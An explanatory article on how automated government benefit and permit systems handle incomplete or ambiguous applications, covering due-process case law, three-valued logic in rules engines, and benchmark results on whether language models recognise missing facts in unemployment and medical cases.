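# How Automated Government Decision Systems Should Handle Incomplete or Ambiguous Applications

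## The choices a system has when an application is incomplete

Government agencies use software to help decide who gets welfare benefits, tax credits, permits and licences. In some programmes the software only sorts documents for an official. In others it issues the decision without an official looking at the case. Either way, it relies on what applicants supply, which is often too little. An application is incomplete if it lacks a fact or document that the rules call for. It is ambiguous if its facts are vague or contradictory, or if the rule can reasonably apply to them in more than one way. The agency must then either decide anyway or find out more.

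Several governments have chosen badly. Michigan's unemployment system accused people of fraud without adequate evidence, Indiana's welfare system denied families benefits over missing paperwork, Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for debts calculated from averaged income, and the UK suspended child benefit because of incomplete travel records. A caseworker with a paper file faces the same choice but makes it one case at a time.

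### From application to decision

An applicant fills in a form and attaches documents. Staff or software extract facts from these, such as income, age and address, and may compare them with records held elsewhere (data matching). The agency applies the eligibility rules to the facts, tells the applicant the outcome, and pays if the application succeeds. An applicant who disagrees can usually ask for a review or appeal.

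Three types of software do most of this work. A rules engine stores eligibility rules as explicit conditions that people write and that change only when people edit them. A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and produces a score, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. A language model, trained on very large amounts of text, can read a claimant's letter and draft a determination. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) group all three under "AI" on the ground that their harms overlap. A mistake in turning a rule into code, or an input error that a clerk might have spotted, affects far more people than one clerk's mistake and is harder for them to contest.

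Types of system differ in how they handle a missing fact. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes early legal expert systems that gave each legally relevant fact its own place in a decision tree and deferred when a fact was unavailable. Building them took painstaking manual work, one legal provision at a time, and they broke when statutes changed. Language models can work from the agency's guidance without that labour, but they tend to produce a confident determination even when the evidence doesn't support one. Many statistical models need a value for every input, so their designers must decide what to substitute for a blank. Substituting an estimate is called imputation. Even a rules engine is safe only if it can store "unknown"; otherwise it may store a blank income as zero and assess the applicant as having no income.

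Agencies are trying software at different points in this process. Colorado's labour department has piloted tools that help its adjudicators decide unemployment claims, while New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information when a claim begins.

### A rent supplement and the ways to fall short of it

An invented benefit will serve as the running example. A city pays a rent supplement to a resident whose monthly income is under 1,500 and who has a dependent child or is aged 65 or over. Written as a condition:

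eligible = resident AND income < 1,500 AND (dependent child OR age ≥ 65)

The rule is short, and an application can still fall short of it in five ways.

The simplest gap is a blank field. If an applicant leaves the question about children empty, it could mean that she has none, that she missed the question, or that she did not know whether her stepson counts. When a document is missing, the agency has the applicant's answer but no proof of it, as when she writes that she earns 1,380 a month but attaches no payslip. A vague answer, such as "about 1,500, depending on shifts", does not give enough information to apply the rule. Records conflict when she states 1,380 and the tax office's wage data show 1,610. Either figure may be wrong, or both may be right for different months.

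The last kind of gap is in the rule itself. Suppose the applicant's son spends half of each week with his father. Everyone agrees on the facts, but it is still unclear whether he is her "dependent child". The agency can ask her for a payslip or a date of birth, but her answer can't settle what "dependent" means. An official, or whoever writes the agency's guidance, has to interpret the word.

Real claims mix these. Afane and colleagues note that in unemployment insurance, claimants may not know which facts matter, employers may describe conduct without supporting detail, and the two accounts may conflict on the point that decides the case. One of their Colorado scenarios concerns a worker who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in a place where the job usually paid $32 to $38. The worker can claim only if the cut was "unreasonable" and the worker objected to it. Whether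 the worker objected is a missing fact. Whether the cut was unreasonable depends partly on other missing facts, such as the employer's finances and whether the cut applied to one person or to everyone in the same class. It also depends partly on judgement once those facts are known.

### Seven responses

Faced with the missing payslip, the city can do one of seven things.

| Response | With the payslip missing | What can go wrong |
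|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pay on the stated income of 1,380 | Her income was higher and the city wants the money back |
| Refuse | Treat the income as unproven | She was eligible and loses the supplement |
| Award provisionally | Pay now, check the payslip afterwards | She spends money that she may have to repay |
| Look in other records | Fetch her wage data from the tax office | The data are old, or belong to someone else |
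| Ask the applicant | Request the payslip by a deadline | The message never reaches her, or she cannot comply |
| Refer to an official | Pass on the case with the gap marked | The case waits in a queue |
| Close the file | End the case with no finding on eligibility | She starts again, perhaps with nothing to appeal |

A grant or refusal is premature if a missing fact could still change the outcome. The opposite error is unnecessary deferral, where the system withholds a decision even though no missing fact could change the outcome. A system abstains when it declines to decide a case itself. Abstention does nothing for the applicant until somebody follows it with another response, usually a request for information or a referral. A request also needs a default outcome that applies if no reply comes.

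A procedural refusal is a refusal for missing paperwork, with no finding that the person is ineligible. Closing a file may amount to the same thing, and the two can look alike to the person who gets no money. The difference has been tested in British housing benefit law, where one regulation let authorities treat certain claims as though they had made no decision on them. *R(H) 3/05*, a ruling published by the UK Tribunals, rejected the defence that a decision is impossible without evidence, because an authority can always decide, if necessary by drawing an inference against the claimant.

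### What each mistake costs

A wrongful refusal leaves an eligible person without money the law intended for her, often for as long as an appeal takes. A wrongful payment seems harmless at first but can later become a debt. Afane and colleagues trace both harms to decisions made before the facts supported them. Either the recipient or the government may bear the loss from a wrongful payment. US disability insurance law lets the government reduce later benefits or seek a refund, with an exception for some recipients who were not at fault. When recipients have no money to recover, the treasury bears the loss.

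Caution can also harm applicants by delaying decisions. New York's rules gave local offices 30 business days to process applications for help with heating bills. In *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recorded average processing times of 21 to 122 days in New York City. Because of the delays, some notices went out more than 105 days after the programme year ended, when the state no longer accepted hearing requests, so those applicants lost their right to challenge the result.

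Paperwork is the easiest burden for an agency to overlook because the people it falls on may never appear in the agency's figures. Every request for documents takes time from work or childcare, and some eligible people give up. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make this point about unhelpful chatbots, which make applying more onerous and can cause eligible people to lose benefits. An agency that demands every document from everyone will grant few applications prematurely, but it will have shifted much of the work of ensuring accuracy onto applicants.

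### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The law limits which of these burdens an agency may impose. Notice means telling a person what the agency has done or intends to do, in time for them to respond. Reasons are the rule and the facts behind the decision. The chance to be heard lets a person give their own account to whoever decides. The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unknown, and a duty to inquire requires the agency to look for some facts itself.

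The leading U.S. case on notice and hearings is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Before stopping welfare payments, New York City had a caseworker discuss the matter with the recipient, sent a letter giving reasons and seven days' notice, and, on request, had a higher official review the papers. Recipients could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires an evidentiary hearing before the city ends welfare payments. The recipient must receive timely notice detailing the reasons, have a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses, and be allowed to bring a lawyer. An impartial person must base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the reasons for it.

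The majority reasoned that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", which makes it harder for that person to fight the agency. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would now have to go on paying money that it "never has owed". The majority accepted that the city would probably not recover such payments but ruled that the recipient's interest outweighed the city's. It found no fault in the city's notice, partly because the city combined a letter with a personal conversation about the precise questions in doubt. An automated system that sends only a letter omits part of the procedure the Court approved.

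*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has repeatedly left open whether applicants have the same protection, but the Second Circuit found in the heating case that, by 2005, every federal appeals court to face the question had said they may. The test is whether the law obliges officials to pay anyone who meets fixed criteria, though applying those criteria can require judgment. In the Second Circuit's *Bellin v. McDonald* (2026), a woman in her late eighties sought round-the-clock home care but was offered eight hours a day, and she could not immediately appeal. The court held that people who qualify have a protected interest in 24-hour care because the state must provide it once it finds the conditions met, even though two nurses might assess the same patient differently. She still lost because the existing procedure was enough, given that the extra delay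 was roughly two to seven weeks and urgent cases had a faster route. On this reasoning, an applicant for the rent supplement, which has fixed criteria, would have a good claim to some protection, although how much is a separate question.

### Weighing one missing payslip

The method for answering it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits. A court weighs three factors:

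1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court ruled that he was not entitled to one. Because disability insurance does not depend on financial need, the Court reasoned that he would probably suffer less hardship than a welfare recipient would. Disability decisions also relied mostly on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. The Court added that the money for more hearings might "come out of the pockets of the deserving". In dissent, Justice Brennan called the assumption of limited hardship speculative and pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home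 to foreclosure and were sleeping in one bed.

The parties also disputed error rates, and their figures show how much an evaluation of such a system can depend on what is counted. Reversals ranged from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall. The Court gave these statistics limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence at each stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then in the file. It also held that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error across the general run of cases. That approach suits software, which applies one policy to every case. The Social Security Administration's *Due Process* (2010), a page of its staff manual, names both rulings as main influences on the agency's procedures.

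Suppose a US city runs a rent supplement. An applicant lives there, has a seven-year-old child, and states an income of $1,380, but sends no payslip. The city's system refuses her the same day.

Her interest is strong because the supplement goes only to people with low incomes, and rent is due even while an appeal is pending. It is a little weaker than a welfare recipient's in *Goldberg*, because she is not losing money she already lives on. The risk of error is high because a missing payslip is poor evidence about income, and plenty of people who forget one will earn under 1,500. The city would spend little on a message naming the payslip, and it does not have to pay anyone while it waits for the reply.

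Invented numbers can illustrate the cost of asking for missing proof. Let p be the share of such applicants who are eligible, r the share of those eligible applicants who send proof when asked, and c the cost of sending a message and processing any reply. Each wrongful refusal avoided then costs c / (p × r). If c is 5, p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, that is about 14, compared with a monthly rent supplement of, say, 200. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten before avoiding a wrongful refusal cost more than one month's payment. The Supreme Court did not make this calculation, and it said that cost alone does not control the answer. An oral hearing before the refusal is much harder to justify, because the question is what one document shows, and that can be settled in writing, as with Eldridge's medical reports.

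The burden of proof does not justify the same-day refusal. Eldridge had to prove his disability, and the rent applicant will normally have to prove her income, so she may lose if she never answers. But that rule applies only after the inquiry ends, and British law explicitly gives the agency a part in the inquiry. In the House of Lords case *Kerr v. Department for Social Development* (2004), a man had claimed the cost of his brother's funeral. The department wanted him to show that none of his siblings was better placed to pay, but he was estranged from them and could not reach them, while the department had access to the information itself. The judges held that the department should bear the consequences of neither side knowing the answer, and pay. Baroness Hale, in a passage that Rightsnet reproduces, described claims as a "co-operative process of investigation" in which the department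 knows what it needs to ask, the claimant generally must answer, and the department must trace information that it can reach and the claimant cannot.

Our applicant can probably find her own payslip, so a British tribunal would expect her to send it once the city had asked. If her employer had closed and the tax office held her wage data, the city would have to look there. If she had written on the form that she lives in another city, a payslip could not make her eligible, so asking for one would waste her time.

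## Checking whether the missing information could change the outcome

An incomplete application may already contain enough to refuse it, for example if it shows that the applicant lives outside the city the programme serves. A case is determinable if its outcome would be the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be. An agency that can recognise determinable cases can decide them at once and ask for more information only when it could change the outcome.

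The definition can be exact. Let k be the facts the agency has, let m be one way of filling in the missing facts (a completion), and let M be the set of all completions that are possible given k. If f is the rule, the case is determinable when

f(k, m) = f(k, m′) for every m and m′ in M.

The outcome f has to include everything the decision determines. If the supplement paid more to people with lower incomes, it might be certain that an applicant would qualify but not how much they would receive.

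M, the set of values the missing information could take, has to include unlikely ones. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical decisions under incomplete information, requires the conclusion to hold under every hypothesis about what is missing, however improbable. Suppose 98% of applicants who leave the income box empty earn less than 1,500. Guessing that the next applicant does too would usually be right, but her case would still not be determinable, because she might earn more. M excludes only impossible values, such as a date of birth that makes an applicant younger than her own child.

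The definition doesn't specify which facts count as already known to the agency. When an applicant states an income of 1,380 and attaches no payslip, her income belongs in k if the city accepts her word, but if the city's rules require proof, it stays among the missing facts until the proof arrives.

### Rules that add up points

Checking every completion sounds laborious, but a rule that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold needs only two sums. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, set out the test for medical scoring systems. Give every missing item its lowest possible score to get the minimum total, S_min, and its highest possible score to get the maximum, S_max. With a threshold θ:

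- the case is determinable if S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ;
- it is open if S_min < θ ≤ S_max.

Their example is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no missing information can change the classification. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the notes omit age and stroke history. The total could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the missing information could change the classification.

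The second patient's notes cover three of the five items, while the first patient's cover two. If a patient were known only to have had a stroke, the case could be decided on that one item. Counting completed fields is therefore a poor way to judge whether an application is ready for a decision.

The same calculation works for a housing list. Suppose a council requires 8 points and awards up to 6 for overcrowding, 4 for medical need and 3 for time waiting. An applicant with 1 point for overcrowding and 2 for waiting has not sent a doctor's letter. Even with all 4 medical points she would have only 7, so the council has no reason to ask for the letter.

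Some points systems are harder to test. If an applicant cannot score on two items at once, such as living alone and having children at home, adding both maximums gives a total that nobody can reach. The council would then defer some cases unnecessarily, though it would not decide any prematurely. A threshold can also depend on other applicants' scores. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) describes publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region, which rank children by points when they have more applications than places. A child with a complete form may have to wait until the school has scored the others.

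### True, false and unknown

The rent supplement has no points. It joins conditions with AND and OR, and for rules of that kind the usual tool is three-valued logic, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. These are the standard tables:

| AND | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | false | unknown |
| **false** | false | false | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | false | unknown |

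| OR | true | false | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **false** | true | false | unknown |
| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |

Each entry in the table comes from replacing "unknown" with true and then with false. If both give the same result, that result is the entry. Otherwise, the entry is "unknown".

Three residents of the city apply under the rule

eligible = resident AND income < 1,500 AND (dependent child OR age ≥ 65)

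| Applicant | Income < 1,500 | Dependent child | Age ≥ 65 | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 40, no child, income blank | unknown | false | false | false |
| Bella, one child, income 1,200, age blank | true | true | unknown | true |
| Clara, 38, one child, income blank | unknown | true | false | unknown |

Anna has no child and is not the required age, so the bracket is false, which makes the whole rule false. The city can refuse her without learning her income. Bella has a child, so the bracket is true whatever Bella's age, and the city can pay her. Clara meets every condition the city can check so far, so it needs to find out her income.

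When requirements are joined by AND, an agency can refuse an application as soon as one of them fails, even if others remain unchecked, but it has to establish all of them before granting it. When conditions are joined by OR, any one of them satisfies the bracket, so the agency has to rule out every one before it can refuse on that ground. If Anna had left her age blank as well, the bracket would be unknown and the city could no longer refuse her.

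A system that overlooks this asymmetry will delay decisions it could already make. Afane and colleagues define the gap in an unemployment claim as the set of requirements that the stated facts do not satisfy, and they call a system well calibrated if it decides only when that set is empty. Taken literally, this definition would delay refusing a claimant who clearly fails one requirement. Their method avoids this because a later step checks whether each gap could change the outcome.

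Recording a vague answer as "unknown" discards information. If Clara writes that she earns between 1,100 and 1,300, every value in that range meets the income condition, so the city can treat the condition as met if it accepts her word. If she writes "about 1,500, depending on shifts", the city can't tell whether she meets it.

### Cases the tables miss

The tables sometimes return "unknown" for a case that is in fact determinable. Suppose the city also offers a heating grant, with a separate route for older people:

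eligible = (age < 65 AND income < 1,500) OR (age ≥ 65 AND income < 1,800)

An applicant earns 1,200 and leaves her age blank. Each bracket becomes unknown AND true, which gives unknown, and joining the two with OR gives unknown again. Yet she qualifies at any age, because she meets the first limit if she is under 65 and the second if she is 65 or over. The tables miss this because they evaluate "under 65" and "65 or over" separately, which loses the fact that one of them must be true.

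This weakness causes unnecessary deferrals but never a premature decision, because when the tables return true or false, every completion agrees. An agency can avoid these deferrals by running the tables first and then trying each completion for the cases that come out unknown. With n missing yes-or-no facts there are at most 2ⁿ completions, which is 8 for three blanks but more than a million for twenty. A missing number doesn't require testing every value, because only the thresholds matter. For the heating grant, testing ages 40 and 70 covers every possible age. The agency could instead add a line to the code that grants the money to anyone earning under 1,500. That changes no outcome, but the code then no longer follows the wording of the law, and whoever updates it has to know why the line is there.

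### How rules engines handle gaps

Oracle's rules engine, Intelligent Advisor (formerly Policy Automation), keeps "unknown" as a value and can list the data still needed for a decision. In the example in Oracle's *Get a list of the data needed to reach a decision*, a program checks whether a claimant qualifies for a low-income allowance without supplying any facts. The engine returns "unknown" and lists three missing items: annual income, date of birth, and whether the claimant is a public housing client. When the program supplies an income of 13,000, a birth date in 1981 and a "yes" on public housing, the engine returns "true". An allowance for families with teenagers takes an extra step because the number of children is unknown. For this allowance, the engine lists the claimant's children and the age of each as required data.

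Oracle's *Intelligent Advisor Best Practice Guide for Policy Modelers* (2020) gives yes-or-no facts a fourth possible value, "uncertain". This is useful because a question nobody has asked calls for a different next step from one the applicant has answered with "I don't know".

The engine should test the case again after every reply, because one answer can make the remaining questions on the list unnecessary, for example by showing that the applicant lives elsewhere. The order of the questions also affects how much time the applicant spends. Suppose an applicant is 40 and has left both the child question and her income blank. Answering the child question takes her a minute, and 30% of people in her position answer "no", which ends the case. Finding a payslip takes 20 minutes, and 20% turn out to earn too much, which also ends it. Asking about the child first takes 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 minutes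 of her time on average, while asking for the payslip first takes 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8. When the conditions are independent and all must be met, the best order starts with the question that has the highest chance of ending the case per minute of the applicant's time.

The research system s(CASP) instead works out separate scenarios. Arias and colleagues used it to build a legal reasoner, s(LAW), and tested it on the Madrid school rules. In their simplified version, a child must meet one common requirement, such as coming from a large family or a family that receives a minimum-income benefit, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school. Children from non-bilingual schools who want the bilingual section also need an English certificate. Student 4 has a sibling at the school but is not from a large family, and nobody knows whether the family receives the benefit or whether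 the student has the certificate.

When a user asks whether Student 4 can obtain a place, s(LAW) returns yes and states the assumption that both unknown facts are true. When the user asks whether the student can end up without a place, it also returns yes, assuming that the family does not receive the benefit. The case is therefore open, and an official who asked only the first question could mistake a conditional yes for a grant. Student 2, by contrast, lacks the English certificate and does not get a place in any scenario. Comparing scenarios also shows which missing fact would turn a refusal into a grant, so the official should ask for that fact.

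Many organisations write their rules as decision tables in a standard called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Drools' *DMN FEEL handbook* lists three truth values in DMN's expression language: true, false and null. *On the Semantics of “null” in DMN* says that null means "undefined", not "unknown". A husband's income is undefined for an applicant who has no husband, and unknown for one who skipped the question. Asking the applicant will help only if the income is unknown.

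The standard's text used to describe the logic as based on SQL, the main language for querying databases, and on another standard, PMML. OMG's *Remove reference to SQL and PMML three value logic to eliminate misinterpretation* (2018) records a complaint that the comparison might lead readers to misunderstand the logic, and OMG removed it. In SQL, a search for applicants with incomes under 1,500 leaves out everyone whose income is blank, and so does a search for those with 1,500 or more. Finding those applicants requires searching specifically for blanks.

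### Blanks stored as zero or "no"

When software cannot store "unknown", the harm depends on which field is blank. If it stores Clara's blank income as zero, it pays her prematurely. Storing a blank child box as "no" can get an eligible parent refused. A pensioner who leaves out her date of birth may be recorded as aged 0 and lose the supplement because applicants must be at least 65. An auditor cannot later tell these values from a zero or "no" that an applicant entered.

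Some programming languages for legal rules do something similar by design. Under default negation, they treat "not X" as true whenever the program cannot prove X. This suits exceptions, since a school should not have to prove that no exception applies before it admits a child. Arias and colleagues warn that it can give unexpected results when information is missing, so they let users record evidence that a fact is true, evidence that it is false, or neither. Afane and colleagues apply the same principle to unemployment claims. They do not treat silence about a fact as evidence that the fact is absent, and a gap favours neither side. Language models often break this principle by filling in a plausible value.

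A blank can count as an answer if the form says so. For example, if the form tells people to leave the children section empty when they have none, the city may treat an empty section as "none", though this will also include people who overlooked the page.

### The US immigration agency's "no blanks" policy

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and reject applications over any blank. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) began doing this with asylum applications in October 2019 and with petitions for U visas, which protect victims of certain crimes, that December. Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Vangala v. USCIS* (2021), an FAQ by the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists common reasons for rejection. Some applicants had left the middle name blank because they had none, or the apartment number blank because they lived in a house. Some had fewer relatives than the form had spaces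 for and left the extra spaces empty. Others had written "none" where USCIS wanted "N/A".

USCIS rejected forms with blank fields, such as the middle name of an applicant who had none, without deciding whether the applicants were eligible. These blanks could not have changed the outcome, because having a middle name does not affect whether someone faces persecution. The applicants also lost their filing dates, which matter because asylum has a one-year deadline and a child can become too old to qualify on a parent's application. USCIS identified 43,501 rejected asylum forms and 17,000 rejected U visa petitions.

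An empty box on an application is ambiguous, but that justifies asking the applicant about it only if the answer could change the outcome.

Applicants sued in November 2020, and USCIS agreed to suspend the policy the following month. In July 2021 a federal court approved a settlement, so no judge ruled on whether the policy was lawful. People whose forms USCIS had rejected got a year to resubmit them, or to report that they already had, in order to keep their original filing date. USCIS also agreed not to extend the policy to other immigration forms for three years unless a statute or regulation changed the criteria. It can still reject a form that lacks a signature, a required fee or the details it needs to open a record, such as a name, address and date of birth.

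Those details show that a field can be necessary without affecting eligibility. Oracle's *Best Practice Guide for Policy Modelers* (2025) tells rule writers to separate eligibility conditions from information the agency needs for other purposes. Nobody qualifies for a benefit by having a particular name, so if the agency needs a person's full name for its records, a separate procedural rule should collect it. Citizenship belongs in the eligibility rule if only citizens can receive the benefit, but not if the agency just wants the answer for its statistics. If a programmer makes "has given a middle name" a required eligibility condition, the software will delay or reject people who leave that field blank, even though it has no bearing on their claim.

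Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new evidentiary policy to reduce frivolous immigration benefits* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, USCIS officers may deny a request without first asking for missing evidence. The earlier guidance told them to ask for it or to give notice that they intended to deny the request. An officer can now refuse someone even if the missing document would have shown that they were eligible.

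### When the rule itself is unclear

The rules discussed so far specify which facts are needed and what follows from them, but a standard such as "good cause" for leaving a job does not. Afane and colleagues note that early legal expert systems worked well for clear tests, such as twenty weeks of employment, and failed on standards like this. An agency's guidance can narrow the problem by listing factors. If the law requires officials to consider a factor and the file has no information about it, Afane and colleagues treat that as a gap. But no list can cover every reason a person might quit, so nobody can check every possible way to fill in the missing information.

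A system can still treat the vague term as "unknown" and check whether the rest of the rule decides the case. In the Colorado pay-cut scenario, a worker who never objected to the new wage has no claim on this ground, whatever "unreasonable" means.

Rule writers can also define the clear cases and leave the ones in between undecided. *Building Information Modeling Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2022) uses s(CASP) to do this for the word "small" in a building regulation. A room under 10 square metres is small and one over 20 is not. For a room in between, or one whose size nobody has recorded, the program considers both possibilities. An unemployment agency could likewise set its software to treat a pay cut of more than half as always unreasonable and one under 2% as never unreasonable, and to send the rest to an official.

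The same test works for conflicting accounts if the system treats each one as a possible completion. The rent applicant's stated 1,380 and the tax office's 1,610 fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the city has to resolve the conflict. If the tax office's records had shown 1,450, she would qualify under either figure. The city should still be wary of assuming that one of the two figures is correct, since both may be out of date. Conflicts about what somebody did are harder to reduce to two values, and Afane and colleagues' system flags them for further fact-finding when the outcome depends on them.

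If a rule has two defensible readings, the system can apply both. The case is determinable when every reading gives the same result, whatever the missing information turns out to be. For the mother whose son spends half of each week with his father, one reading of "dependent child" accepts half the week, while another requires the child to live mainly with the applicant. She qualifies under both readings if she is 67 and earns 1,200, and fails under both if she earns 1,900. The city needs somebody to interpret the phrase only if she is under 65 and earns less than 1,500. The system can then show the official both results and the wording that makes them differ.

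Arias and colleagues run this check for *force majeure*, an exceptional event beyond anyone's control, which can let a child attend a school outside the home district. Student 3 lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school, so gets a place only if *force majeure* applies. Student 1 has a sibling there, so the outcome is the same either way.

s(LAW) handles official discretion in a similar way. A school may add a criterion of its own, so s(LAW) works out one scenario with the criterion and one without it. It excludes unlawful options. A criterion favouring foreign students can win Student 5 a place, but one favouring a particular ethnic group cannot help Student 6, because it discriminates by race. The school chooses among the lawful options, and most Spanish legal scholars oppose fully automating such choices.

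These checks cover only the readings that somebody has written into the system. If a tribunal later adopts a third reading of "dependent child", the city will have to re-examine the cases it decided because the first two readings gave the same result.

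## How well language models notice that information is missing

Someone has to notice that a fact is missing before anyone can check whether it would change the outcome. The gap is obvious when a form has a blank field, but less so in a claimant's letter. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts missing facts with ambiguity. An ambiguous request usually contains its competing readings, but nothing in the text indicates a missing fact, and a language model can assume a value for it without saying so and answer confidently. An agency that uses a model to read applications needs to know how often this happens.

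### The Colorado unemployment test

Afane and colleagues at Stanford worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the materials it uses to train its adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law, most about people who had quit, lost a job for misconduct or might not be available for work. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive".

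The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. They gave every system the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The basic prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that facts might be missing. The researchers then gave three of the systems stronger instructions to check each statutory requirement, answer "inconclusive" when critical information was absent, and name the missing facts.

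| System | Complete cases correct, basic prompt | Incomplete cases left open, basic prompt | Complete cases correct, stronger instructions | Incomplete cases left open, stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the basic prompt, overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56%.

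The systems also differed in which wrong answer they gave. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. If an agency acted on these answers, people would lose income while out of work because nobody had asked them for the missing information.

Stronger instructions helped every system they were tried on. With them, GPT 5.2 left open 90% of incomplete cases instead of 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%, which means it was now withholding decisions it had enough information to make. Afane and colleagues call this a trade-off between determination and deferral, but the evidence for it comes mostly from GPT 5.2. Gemini 3 lost only two percentage points on complete cases, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete cases.

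The team also tried five established prompting techniques on GPT 5.2, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. With these techniques, the model left 49% to 64% of incomplete cases undecided. Adding an instruction to look for missing information raised that range to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases dropped to between 50% and 74%.

### A checklist before the decision

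Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the model list what the law requires before it may decide anything. SPEC splits the work between agents, which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions. A planning model tailors those instructions to each case. The steps are:

1. A retrieval program copies every relevant passage from the guidance in full and draws no conclusions.
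2. An agent turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from case law.
3. Another agent compares the checklist with the claim. It marks an item "satisfied" if the facts clearly meet it, and quotes the passage that shows this. Otherwise it marks the item "unaddressed" and judges whether the gap is critical.
4. A supervising agent reviews this work, overturns any finding that is legally insufficient, and asks whether each remaining gap could really change the outcome.
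5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. If one does, it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts an adjudicator should find out.

The checking agent also has rules about what information is enough. To assess how serious misconduct was, for example, it needs the frequency, extent and intent.

With the basic prompt, Sonnet 4.5 left only 8% of incomplete cases open. SPEC, running on the same model, left 89% of them open and was correct on 89% of complete cases.

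To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time. Replacing the tailored instructions with fixed ones reduced the share of incomplete cases left open to 83%. Merging the checklist and checking agents reduced it to 73%, and merging the checking and supervising agents reduced it to 70%. A single agent doing all three jobs left 75% open. Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisor contributes most, but the difference between 70% and 75% is only about seven cases. The stronger result is the gap between a single agent working through a checklist (75%) and Sonnet 4.5 with strong instructions alone (44%). Using three agents adds another 14 points and requires more computing.

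SPEC's even balance also depends on the model underneath. With Gemini 3 it leaned towards deciding, and with GPT 5.2 towards deferring.

### Does every requirement have to be satisfied?

Afane and colleagues count every requirement that the stated facts do not satisfy as a gap. Taken literally, this definition would prevent every refusal on a list of requirements like the rent supplement's, not just delay some. Suppose an applicant earns 1,900, which fails the income requirement, and skips the question about children. Answering that question would not permit a refusal, because the income requirement would still count as a gap. With a list of grounds for disqualification, the definition would instead block decisions for the claimant. A claimant accused of misconduct should win once the facts disprove one element of it, but that element would still count as a gap.

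SPEC evidently does not apply the definition literally, since it correctly decided 90% of ineligible cases. But the Colorado questions do not test whether it would refuse the high earner without asking about her children, because none of their incomplete cases contains a disqualifying fact. The checking agent's instructions could cause an unnecessary deferral, because they treat a gap as critical if either a statute requires the fact or the fact could change the outcome. A safer checklist would use three-valued logic, marking each requirement as met, failed or unknown.

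### How the mix of cases affects the score

Real adjudicators in another study sought more facts in 87% of claims, and Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage would probably be even larger in practice. That holds against Sonnet 4.5 but not against GPT 5.2 with strong instructions. If 87% of claims really did need more facts, GPT 5.2 would score

0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68 ≈ 0.87

and SPEC would score 0.89. SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points to two. A program that never decided anything would also score 0.87, so an agency should look at complete and incomplete cases separately.

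The Colorado gaps are also tidier than real ones because Afane and colleagues created them by removing facts from complete cases, a limitation they acknowledge. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) similarly criticize legal benchmarks in general for giving models facts that an expert has already selected and ordered. They cite a survey of US federal courts in which judges and clerks reported that people without lawyers often omit material information or bury important facts in a long narrative. Benefit claimants are likely to write in much the same way.

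### Settled and open cases in medicine

Medical scoring systems make it possible to test models on incomplete cases that can still be decided. For *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe and colleagues wrote complete cases for 16 of these systems and then removed facts from them. This produced 30 incomplete cases in which the remaining facts still determined the result and 32 in which they did not. They tested each of eight models only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly, so that errors would reflect poor reasoning rather than ignorance of the rules.

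With a basic prompt, the models got 93% to 100% of complete cases right. On incomplete cases that were settled, they scored between 80% and 100%. On open cases, where they should have answered "unable to determine", they scored between 11% and 64%. GPT-5.2 scored lowest on open cases, at 11%, but step-by-step reasoning raised its score to 57%.

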